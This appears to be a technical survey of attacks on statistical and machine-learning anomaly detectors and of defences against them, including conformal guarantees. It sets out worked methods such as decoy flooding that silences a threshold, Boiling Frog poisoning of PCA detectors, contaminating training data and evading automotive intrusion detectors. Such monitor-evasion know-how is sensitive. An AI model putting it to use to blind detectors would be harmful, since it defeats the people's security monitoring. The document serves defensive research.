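These estimates assume that F1 and AUC-PR come from the same scores, which isn't certain. Fresno's F1 before the attack was 0.98, which would require an AUC-PR of at least 0.86, but the published AUC-PR is 0.83.

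### Changes that leave the score exactly as it was

BETA changes the anomaly score, but some attackers can do harm without changing it. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that compare readings from several sources. Such a detector calculates several residuals, which measure how far the readings depart from their usual relationships, and combines them into one anomaly score.

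For a small example, suppose three thermometers in a machine normally agree. The detector has two residuals, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃, and its score is the sum of their squares. An attacker adds b₁, b₂ and b₃ to the readings. The residuals change by Jb, where J is the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1):

change in the residuals = (b₁ − b₂, b₂ − b₃)

Both changes are zero whenever b₁ = b₂ = b₃. For example, if the attacker adds 5 degrees to all three thermometers, the residuals and the score stay the same, so no threshold can separate the attacked inputs from the originals.

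An attacker with more controls than the detector has residuals can always make changes that are invisible to the detector. Here there are two equations and three unknowns, so there must be a nonzero solution. With m controls and r residuals, the invisible changes form the null space of J, which has at least m − r dimensions.

Limiting an attacker to fewer inputs doesn't guarantee detection, because residuals can duplicate one another. If the two residuals were x₁ − x₂ and 2(x₁ − x₂), an attacker who controlled only the first two thermometers could add 5 degrees to both readings without changing either residual.

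Some invisible changes are harmless. A cooling system that responds to the average temperature would react to the extra 5 degrees, but one that responds to x₁ − x₃ wouldn't. Chebolu and colleagues therefore count an invisible change as a blind spot only if it affects a particular prediction made from the readings.

Real detectors usually aren't linear, so J describes their response only to small changes, which is what "blind to first order" means. However, Chebolu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the attacker can adjust the readings along a curve that keeps every residual exactly constant.

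The idea goes back at least to 2009, when Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker could falsify power grid measurements without changing the residuals that operators check. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) applies a related idea to the data engineers use to design a control system.

### Blind spots in a hydraulic machine

Chebolu and colleagues tested this on 2,205 operating cycles of a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. They summarised each channel by its mean, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum, which gives 85 numbers per cycle. The detector's residuals are the r combinations of these numbers that vary least in normal operation. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of scores in a validation set.

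Separate models used the same readings to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The attacker wanted worn parts to look healthy. For each compromised channel, they could only multiply the readings by one factor and add a constant.

With eight residuals, the detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. But when Chebolu and colleagues checked groups of one to four channels against each of the four predictions, the detector had a first-order blind spot in 64.7% of cases. Random changes are a poor test for blind spots. In the thermometer example, three random changes will almost never be equal, so the detector flags nearly all of them, but an attacker can choose equal ones.

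With four residuals or fewer, the detector was blind in at least 98.9% of cases. Most groups had three or four channels, and therefore six or eight controls, so attackers usually had more controls than there were residuals, which is enough to explain this result. It can't explain the result for eight residuals, because no group had more than eight controls. Those residuals must have overlapped, and one likely reason is that the summaries nearly duplicate each other. For example, the mean and root mean square of a steady channel are almost equal, so a residual that compares them is little help in detecting whether both are wrong.

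When the detector used all 85 residuals, any change that affected a prediction also changed at least one residual, but not necessarily by enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose the thermometer example had a third residual, the average temperature. Adding 5 degrees to every reading would change it, but might not trigger an alarm if the machine's temperature normally varied by 10 degrees. Lowering the threshold might then catch the attack, but with more false alarms.

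Chebolu and colleagues measure these partly visible cases by the smallest change in the residuals that shifts a prediction by one unit:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, over all b with u·b = 1

Here u is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attacker's controls. If Γ is zero, the detector cannot detect the attack. When the attacker controlled one temperature sensor and one vibration sensor, Γ was about 450 times larger for the cooler than for the accumulator. The attack moved the accumulator prediction by 0.13 standard units and the cooler prediction by 0.0008. So an attack through the same sensors, against the same detector, can be dangerous for one prediction and almost harmless for another.

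A small Γ doesn't guarantee that a full attack will succeed, because the attacker has a limited budget and the approximation gets worse with larger changes. Chebolu and colleagues therefore searched for attacks that made a faulty part look healthier without raising an alarm. They found such attacks in 94 of 680 test cases, or about 14%. Attacks that only followed the gradient of the prediction produced more wrong predictions, but at least 94.8% of them raised an alarm.

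The experiments also included GDN and TranAD, which uses a transformer to model sensor readings. Neither had an exact blind spot in any of 128 combinations of channels and predictions. Attacks still succeeded without raising an alarm in 24 to 34 combinations for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD, depending on how the data was split.

Another source of information can remove a blind spot. In a second dataset, a model predicted crop yields from rainfall, temperature, irrigation, fertiliser and acreage. An attacker could control any of 31 combinations of these five sources, and the detector had a harmful blind spot for six of them. Checking the fertiliser figures directly reduced the six to two, and checking the acreage as well removed them all.

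### Messages inside a car

Attackers face simpler restrictions in cars. A car's control units exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to verify the sender. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on recordings from two cars. Two detectors were autoencoders and four predicted the next message. All six learned only from normal traffic, unlike the classifiers in Hossain and Moriano's study.

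The attacker altered only their own malicious messages, and every altered value had to be a whole number that fitted into the right part of the message. The most effective method, DeepFool, estimates how far an input must move to cross the threshold. If the score is 5, the threshold is 3 and the gradient has length 4, it moves the input by (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, plus a little extra. It then rounds the values, recalculates the score and repeats the process if necessary.

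The table shows how many percentage points of TPR the detectors lost on average. BIM, the basic iterative method, is closely related to PGD.

| Attack | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker has only its training data | Attacker has only similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with shrinking steps | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| BIM with Euclidean steps | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

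An attacker without access to the detector has to train a substitute, and using one reduced DeepFool's effect by two thirds. Training the substitute on the detector's own training data, instead of other data from the same car, made almost no difference.

(The last column may be slightly too high. For one of the seven types of attack, substitutes with the same architecture as the target did far better than the others. Longari and colleagues found no such advantage overall, and the pattern looks more like that of an attacker who knows the detector.)

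The larger autoencoder, CANdito, seemed the most robust, but the attack on it was probably weak. Attackers who knew the detector lowered CANdito's average TPR from about 76% to 71%, and that of Short LSTM, one of the four predictors, from 71% to 47%. An attacker with full knowledge of a detector should do at least as well as one without it. Yet in a test with replayed messages, attacks computed on CANdito itself lowered its TPR by at most 13.5 points, while attacks computed on a different network lowered it by 21.

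Some alterations made replayed messages easier to detect. The smaller autoencoder looks at one message at a time, and each replayed message was genuine when first sent, so the autoencoder could detect almost none of them. After the attacker altered replayed messages to fool a different detector, the smaller autoencoder detected up to 7% of them.

Other alterations evaded detection but undid the attack. In several cases, the altered values were close to what the real control unit would have sent, so the car would have behaved normally. Counting these cases as successful evasions overstates the danger.

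The calculations may also take too long to do while the car is moving. Longari and colleagues tried preparing sequences in advance and sending them when the traffic resembled the original recording. This worked well for two of the 12 message types, both of which have values that change slowly. For one prepared sequence, there were nearly 1,800 suitable moments to send it. The other ten types offered few opportunities.

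### Transfer to other detectors

Bunzel and Siwakoti found an even larger gap between calculated and usable attacks in smart-home traffic. The attack worked best when it changed each bit of the packets' timing by 0.5, but a real packet cannot contain half a bit. Most of the evasion disappeared once they saved the traffic as ordinary packets.

Although the attack had lost most of its benefit, the saved packets were still recognisable as altered. A small extra detector that used only timing caught 98.6% of the altered traffic, with one false alarm in 1,342 clean samples. Bunzel and Siwakoti designed this detector knowing that the attacker would change only the timing, so an attacker who changed something else might avoid it.

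(There is also some doubt about the attack itself. The published formula raises the reconstruction error, which would make malicious traffic look more suspicious. The sign may simply be wrong in the paper.)

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer to a detector the attacker can't see. Chebolu and colleagues repeated their hydraulic attacks with substitute models. The median effect on the predictions was 0.155 when the attacker knew the real models, between 0.058 and 0.156 with substitutes of the same type, and 0.089 with a substitute of a different type. These attacks hardly changed the real detector's residuals, probably because any model trained on this machine's data learns similar relationships between the sensors.

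Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, trained one small neural network as a substitute and used it to attack six classifiers. For records from electric-vehicle charging stations, they altered only continuous values, such as energy and cost, and kept them within valid ranges. Here are the TPRs of three classifiers under PGD:

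| Classifier | No attack | Budget 0.11 | Budget 0.31 | Budget 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 92% | 84% | 69% | 51% |
| Random forest | 91% | 83% | 68% | 50% |
| Neural network | 93% | 89% | 79% | 62% |

The attack transferred even to decision trees, which work very differently from the substitute. If the values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget, 0.91, allows the attacker to replace most of them with values from a normal charging session. Half of the anomalies were still detectable at that budget, so the substitute's gradients seem to have been a poor guide to what the real classifiers label as normal.

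Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, also used a single neural network to generate attacks, but on network traffic. On average, 41% of the altered attacks evaded the other models. Training a group of models on altered examples lowered this to 3%. But the attacks weren't designed against the retrained models, so an attacker who adapted to them might do better.

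### Why resetting the threshold is difficult here

Most of these experiments don't report what would happen with a new threshold. In many of them, the attacker alters only malicious inputs, which leaves the normal scores unchanged. Resetting the threshold in the usual way, such as to the 99th percentile of fresh normal scores, would therefore give the old threshold again, apart from sampling error. To catch the altered attacks, the defender has to lower the threshold deliberately and accept more false alarms.

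In the car study, a slightly lower threshold could catch many of the attack messages, because Longari and colleagues' methods stop as soon as a message's score falls below the threshold. This would work only until the attacker adapted, and the published TPRs don't show how low the scores could go.

The car detectors also could tolerate few additional false alarms. Even before any evasion, when the attacker gradually changed one signal, Short LSTM had a TPR of 63% and an average precision of 29%, so about 71% of its alarms were false.

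BETA can also raise the scores of normal readings, causing false alarms. If the defender resets the threshold using recent scores, these high scores raise the threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to lower a real anomaly's score as much to hide it.

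## Attacks on the data from which thresholds are set

When a defender recalibrates the threshold on recent scores, anyone who sends inputs can influence it, including attackers. A small number of inputs can be enough to stop a monitor from flagging anomalies, even if its scores still separate them from normal inputs.

### How 101 inputs silence a monitor

Suppose a monitor stores its last 10,000 scores and keeps its threshold at the 101st highest, so that at most 1% of them exceed it. Scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is currently 0.8, and no normal input scores as high as 0.9. An attacker plans an intrusion that would score 0.9.

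The attacker first sends 101 harmless but very strange inputs, which all score 1.0. Any threshold below 1.0 now has at least 101 scores above it, so the monitor must raise its threshold to 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the monitor no longer flags anything, including the intrusion.

If the 101 decoys arrive in a row, each one sets off an alarm, because the threshold reaches 1.0 only after the last one. The monitor then stays silent for the next 9,900 inputs, until the first decoy drops out of the stored scores. The attacker has to supply just over 1% of the traffic to keep it silent. The 101 alarms may not attract much attention, since the monitor normally raises about 100 for every 10,000 inputs.

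The detector still scores the intrusion above 9,899 of the 10,000 stored inputs, an AUROC of about 0.99, and resetting the threshold to 0.8 would catch it. The harm comes from the monitor automatically raising its threshold in response to false alarms, whereas in a flood against a fixed threshold it comes from the false alarms themselves.

The attack also works on scores with no maximum, as long as 101 decoys score at least as high as the planned intrusion. Zohrevand and Glässer use the established term "masking" for cases like this, in which some outliers hide another.

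The stricter the false positive target, the fewer decoys the attacker needs. If the monitor stores N scores and lets a share q of them exceed the threshold, the attack takes ⌊qN⌋ + 1 decoys. With 10,000 stored scores, that means 11 decoys for a target of 0.1% and one for a target of 1 in 100,000. This is a problem because rare intrusions call for very low false positive rates, as Axelsson's calculation showed.

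### Raising the data rate

The rule that Bridges and colleagues proposed in 2017 for limiting alerts has a related weakness. Under this rule, the detector flags events whose p-value is below a threshold. The p-value is the probability, under the detector's model of normal data, of an event at least as unusual as the one observed. The threshold is the number of alerts people can handle per minute divided by the number of events per minute.

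Bridges and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the data rate can lower the threshold to zero, at which point the detector flags nothing. In their test, the detectors produced about 4,650 scores a minute, so a limit of one alert a minute gave a threshold of about 0.000215. An attacker who multiplied the traffic by 100 would cut this to 0.00000215.

The extra traffic can be ordinary, though that wouldn't work against the percentile rule, because ordinary traffic would leave the 99th percentile roughly where it was.

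A mild version of this happened by accident in their experiment. They merged recordings of an attack into background traffic, which nearly doubled the data rate during the attack and so roughly halved the threshold. The true positive rate was 0.21% and precision was 32%, compared with 0.40% and 86% for a fixed threshold designed for the same number of alerts. The detectors still raised nearly 50 alerts when the attack began.

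Bridges and colleagues consider the weakness easy to fix with a separate detector that monitors the data rate. That detector should detect a sudden flood of data, but it wouldn't identify the event the flood was hiding. An attacker might also avoid it by waiting for a naturally busy hour.

### Slow poisoning

Decoys with the maximum score are conspicuous, but the gradual attack that Zohrevand and Glässer sketched is harder to notice because its inputs stay just under the threshold.

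*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack called the "Boiling Frog" strategy. The target was a backbone network's anomaly detector, which used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most, and the detector scores the remaining variation. The attacker gradually added more traffic along the route they planned to attack later, so that PCA would learn to treat large variations there as normal.

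With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. A week of poisoning that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead increased traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks, the denial-of-service attack had a 50% chance of going undetected.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) used ROC curves to study poisoning and found that even small amounts could undermine the detector. ROC curves cover every threshold, so the attack must have damaged the scores as well as the threshold.

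Slow poisoning can take effect within hours. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, first published in 2009, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues studied systems that estimate delays between computers by giving each one a position on a virtual map. Some of these systems reject position updates that look like outliers. In one experiment, 5% of the computers sent slightly false updates that stayed within the limit for rejection. The median error in the estimated delays, normally below 15%, reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours.

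Inputs below a percentile threshold can't raise it, because they don't increase the number of scores above it. But they can raise a threshold calculated from the average and spread of recent scores. Suppose normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor sets its threshold three standard deviations above the mean. An attacker supplies a share p of the inputs and keeps them just under the current threshold. Each update then raises the threshold a little, towards a limit of:

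3 / √(1 − 10p)

An attacker who controls 5% of the inputs can raise the threshold from 3 to about 4.24 without setting off an alarm. If the attacker controls 10% or more, the threshold rises without limit for as long as the attack continues.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved similar results for a detector that scores an input by its distance from the average of the stored examples. The threshold is a fixed radius, and the attacker drags the average towards the planned attack by placing inputs at the edge of the accepted region. Suppose the detector starts with n examples and the attacker adds i more. The distance D that the average moves, measured in radii, depends on whether the detector forgets old data:

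- If it keeps everything, D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).
- If it keeps only n examples, D = i/n (on average, if it discards examples at random).

With 1,000 examples, moving the average by three radii takes at least 19,000 inputs in the first case and 3,000 in the second. However, a detector that never discards old examples also adapts very slowly to real changes.

These formulas apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the rest keeps its original average, the expected shift in the overall average never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average by only about 0.05 radii, and moving it by a full radius requires half the traffic.

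Some attacks succeed after moving the detector's average by much less than a full radius. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 attacks on real web traffic, using a detector with 250 training examples. Depending on the attack, the attacker had to send poisoned inputs equal to between 0% and 35% of the number of training examples before the attack went undetected. The average moved about half as fast as the formula predicts, so even the hardest attack needed to move it only about 0.18 radii. By the formula for an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, that would take a share of about 15%.

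### Contaminated training data at a water plant

A study from August 2026 kept damage to the scores separate from damage to the threshold. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*, trained 11 detectors on supposedly normal records from the SWaT water plant. They contaminated the training data in three ways:

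- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records, labelled as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise slightly altered some of the normal records.

The number of added or altered records ranged from 1% to 10% of the original training set. For each contaminated detector, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold that gave a high F1 on clean, labelled validation data. This threshold is close to an oracle one, so most of the remaining loss must come from the scores.

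| Detector | What it scores | Clean F1 | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | Density compared with nearby points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
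| PCA | Variation outside the main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each reading by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| MCD | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

About 12% of the records are attacks, so flagging every record would give an F1 of about 0.22. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD did no better than this even with new thresholds, scoring between 0.20 and 0.22. Random injection at 1% reduced KNN's F1 from 0.848 to about 0.335. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, although Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level.

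KNN collapses because, once the stored "normal" data includes five records of an attack, similar attack records have close neighbours and get low scores. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because a random split put neighbouring moments of the same attacks into both the training and test data. Planting records of one attack might not hide a different one.

The isolation forest lost nothing, but it wasn't very good to begin with. It missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

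PCA's small loss seems to conflict with the Boiling Frog results, probably because the attacks differed. Rubinstein and colleagues designed their traffic to change the directions that PCA learns, whereas Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records.

Using clean validation data also kept the planted attacks out of the threshold calculation. With 10% injection, about 9% of the training records were attacks. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores would have flagged only 1% of the training records, and so at most 11% of the planted attacks. A detector can therefore fail when its threshold is set on contaminated data, even if its scores still separate attacks from normal records.

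### Poisoning a drift detector

Software changes, so a malware classifier gradually becomes outdated. Some companies could use a drift detector to find files unlike the classifier's training data and send them to an analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent. In most tests, the analyst could examine 500 files from a month's collection, so to evade detection the malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the 500 files with the most drift.

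The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models. They then computed a single set of changes to apply to every malware file. For Windows files, they could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and only by increasing them.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. With one substitute, the success rate rose from 77.7% at a limit of 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to 100% at 0.75. But when CADE was also checking the files, very large changes could reduce the attacker's success, because CADE's training data contained no such large values and it treated them as drift. Transcendent was less sensitive to very large changes. It measures how far a file is from the boundary between malware and harmless files, so a file far into the harmless side can look typical even if nothing in the training data resembles it.

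The attacker poisoned the models by making the same changes to harmless files and getting those files into the training set with their correct labels. The classifier then learned to associate the changes with harmless software. A hundred poisoned Windows files were enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time against the classifier alone.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful. CADE uses an autoencoder to summarise each file as a short list of numbers, then compares that summary with the average for each class. In one test with eight-number summaries, increasing the poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the distance between the altered malware and the harmless average, from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to rebuild them, and there isn't enough room near the average.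 With 128-number summaries, the same increase reduced the distance slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so defenders can't count on this effect.

These attacks change the scores, but an attacker could also target the limit of 500 files. Submitting 500 strange, harmless files could fill the analyst's quota for the month. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and they set the cut-off using files the attacker hadn't touched.

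### Why not leave the threshold alone?

A threshold that never changes can't be poisoned, but it goes out of date. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that new devices, software patches and protocols can change what is normal. A detector that doesn't adapt then raises many false alarms and misses attacks.

The OWAD system first tests whether the distribution of scores has changed. If it has, OWAD selects a small set of new inputs that accounts for most of the change. People then label these inputs, and OWAD updates the detector with the ones they confirm as normal. The update is meant to preserve what the detector learned from older data that is still valid.

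The human check is essential because, as Han and colleagues note, a detector trained only on normal data can't tell a new kind of normal behaviour from a real anomaly. OWAD also has people check every new input that scores outside the range of the previously checked ones. In the example with 101 decoys, a person would therefore check the decoys, unless some of the previously checked inputs had already scored 1.0.

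### Trusted calibration data

Setting the threshold only on data that the attacker couldn't have influenced defeats both the 101 decoys and slow poisoning of the threshold. It can't repair damaged scores, such as those of LOF, KNN and ABOD at the water plant, and it requires someone to keep collecting new trusted data.

Setting the threshold from trusted data also fails if another part of the system keeps learning from untrusted inputs. Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked a system that assigned computers positions on a virtual map. Trusted computers communicated only with one another and chose the outlier filter's settings. The other computers used these settings but still accepted position updates from attackers. Small false updates passed the filter, and the attackers used them to split the map into two separate groups.

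It takes less work to leave out every input that raised an alarm. This stops the decoys, but it also removes the highest-scoring normal inputs each time. If the monitor starts with an FPR of 1% and repeatedly resets the threshold to the 99th percentile of the inputs it accepted, the FPR rises to about 2% after one reset and 10.5% after ten, even without an attack.

### Limits on speed

Limiting how fast the threshold can move prevents a sudden jump. If it can rise by at most 1% a day, doubling it takes 70 days, which gives people time to notice. But if a software update doubles all the normal scores overnight, the same limit could leave operators with excess false alarms for ten weeks.

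Limiting how fast traffic can change also doesn't stop a patient attacker. The Boiling Frog attack increased traffic by 5% a week, or about 0.7% a day, so a 1% daily limit would have let it through. Limiting the total change since a person last checked the threshold would be safer, although real changes would then require more frequent checks.

### Thresholds that resist outliers

The median is much harder to move than the 99th percentile, because an attacker must control about half the data to move the median as far as they like. A threshold can use the median in place of the mean, and the median distance from the median in place of the standard deviation. If the data follow a bell curve, multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives the standard deviation.

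The table compares three rules on 10,000 scores that normally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first attack, 101 decoys score 100. In the second, the attacker keeps 5% of the inputs just below the threshold for as long as it takes to reach the limit.

| Rule | Threshold before | After 101 decoys | After slow poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 100 | 2.33 |
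| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 3.00 | 31.2 | 4.24 |
| Median plus 3 scaled median distances | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.26 |

The median rule does well in both attacks, but it sets the threshold from the middle of the data, so it relies on an assumption about the extremes that can be badly wrong. Bridges and colleagues examined a network detector that discarded the most unusual 15% of its data before fitting a bell curve. They chose a threshold that should have produced two alerts, but it produced over 60. The real data had far more extreme values than a bell curve, and discarding the outliers probably made the mismatch worse.

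### An alarm on the threshold itself

A monitor can also raise an alarm when its own threshold changes too much. Comparing today's threshold with yesterday's is a poor way to catch slow poisoning, because a rise of 1% a day looks small but brings the threshold to about 2.4 times its original value after 90 days. Comparing the threshold with an old, trusted value would reveal the increase.

No single method of comparing two windows of data is reliable against an attacker who knows how it works. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) studied such methods in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. Comparing two adjacent sliding windows can miss a pattern whose period equals the window length, because both windows always contain the same mixture of data. In a simulation with windows of 100 points, this method missed such a pattern, while a comparison with a fixed reference window of 150 points detected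 it. Combining methods helps because the attacker's pattern then has to evade all of them.

A drop in the number of alarms is another warning sign. A monitor that normally flags 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of flagging none of 500 independent inputs, so a lack of alarms after the 101 decoys should soon look suspicious.

But an attacker could keep exactly 100 decoys among the last 10,000 scores. The decoys would continue to set off alarms, so the alarm rate would stay at about 1%, while the threshold would rise to the highest normal score, typically from 2.33 to about 3.85 for the bell curve in the table. To notice, the defender would have to watch the threshold as well as the alarm rate.

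Kloft and Laskov suggest returning their detector to a safe earlier version and temporarily switching off updates whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the detector's average by at most about 0.06 radii in expectation. Somebody has to check which alarms are false, however, and an attacker who causes false alarms can keep updates switched off until the detector is out of date.

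## Statistical guarantees under attack

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee, such as a limit on the false positive rate. Most of these guarantees assume that nobody has altered the inputs. A few newer ones allow for an attacker, but only one who makes small changes or has limited control.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal detector compares each new score with the scores of n normal inputs held back from training, called the calibration set. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) gives the usual formula for the p-value:

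p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005. Unusual inputs have low p-values. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.01 is the same as flagging every score above the tenth-highest calibration score. This is the percentile rule again, but with a proof that the FPR is at most 1%.

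The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and each new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nothing would indicate which one was new. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The proof works for any scoring model, regardless of its accuracy.

A false-alarm attack breaks this assumption because the attacker alters a normal input so that its anomaly score ranks near the top, but leaves the calibration inputs unchanged. Planting anomalies in the calibration set also breaks it. An evasion attack leaves the guarantee intact because the guarantee covers only normal inputs. If an attacker makes every anomaly score like a normal input, the FPR is still at most 1%, but the TPR may also be only 1%.

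Even without an attacker, the 1% limit on the FPR holds only on average over the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With 999 scores, the actual FPR will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter guarantee by adjusting the p-values so that the limit holds for the calibration set actually in use, with a probability the defender chooses.

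Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs positively correlated, which can invalidate a test that combines them. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. At the usual setting, it should raise a false alarm for 5% of normal batches. Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate rises to about 20% when the samples are large and there are three times as many new inputs as calibration scores.

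### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

As Axelsson's calculation showed, a low FPR can still leave most alarms false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, counting the share as zero if the detector flags nothing. The standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For N inputs and a target rate q, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
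2. Give the i-th lowest a cutoff of i·q/N, and find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
3. Flag the i inputs with the lowest p-values.

With five inputs and a target of 10%, the cutoffs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.045, 0.07, 0.3 and 0.8, only the first is below its cutoff, so the procedure flags only that input.

The cutoffs work because at most about i·q of the normal inputs have p-values of i·q/N or lower. If the procedure flags i inputs, at most about a fraction q of them should therefore be normal. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also presents the result.

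In effect, Benjamini–Hochberg recalibrates the threshold for every batch, and the more low p-values a batch contains, the more lenient the threshold becomes.

### The floor under the p-values

With n calibration scores, an input's p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the input is. With 999 scores, this floor is 0.001. If the detector tests 1,000 inputs at a target false discovery rate of 10%, the cutoff is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the second smallest, and so on, reaching 0.001 only for the tenth smallest. So the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. Ten inputs at the floor are enough, as are 20 with p-values of 0.002.

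Suppose the batch contains five anomalies, all scoring far above every calibration score. If the detector flags anything, it flags at least ten inputs, so at least half of its alarms are false. To keep the average share of false alarms below 10%, it can raise alarms in at most 20% of such batches. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gives a general form of this limit and notes that it applies "even with a perfectly separating score". An attacker who spreads an intrusion thinly over many batches could therefore go unnoticed without altering any scores.

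The p-values create this form of saturation, since the raw scores may still rank the extreme inputs correctly. The obvious remedy is more calibration data. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026), a paper on choosing guide molecules for gene editing, shows that with N inputs and a target of q, flagging a single input requires at least N/q − 1 calibration scores. For 2,000 candidate guides at a target of 10%, that is 19,999, and the public dataset the paper examines has ten. In Axelsson's example, with 20 intrusive records among a million, a detector would need about 500,000 calibration scores to flag only those 20.

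Another remedy is to randomize the p-value. An input that scores above the whole calibration set gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/(n + 1), so 1/(n + 1) is no longer the minimum. But a single blatant anomaly in a batch of 1,000 needs a p-value below 0.0001 to be flagged on its own, and with 999 calibration scores the chance of that is only 10%. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) also warns that independent random draws don't make the p-values independent, because the p-values still share a calibration set.

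Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and use the area under its tail as the p-value. This method detected anomalies in cases where the ordinary p-values detected none. However, it loses the exact guarantee, because the smoothed p-values are only approximately valid, and only with enough calibration data.

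### Adding false alarms by changing a few p-values

An attacker can exploit the way Benjamini–Hochberg relaxes its threshold. In the example with five inputs, suppose the attacker alters the most ordinary one so that its p-value falls from 0.8 to 0.001:

| Place in the ranking | Cutoff | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.045 |
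| 4 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The fourth p-value is now within its cutoff, so the procedure flags four inputs instead of one. Two of the new alarms are for inputs the attacker did not modify.

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, simulated this attack with 900 normal inputs, 100 anomalies and a target FDR of 10%. The table shows the FDR after the attack, with a column for each distance between the average anomaly and the average normal input, in standard deviations.

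| p-values changed | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

The attack does the most damage when anomalies are hard to distinguish from normal inputs. The procedure would then usually flag nothing without the attack, so a single planted alarm makes up the whole list. When the anomalies are obvious, planted alarms are a small share of a long list.

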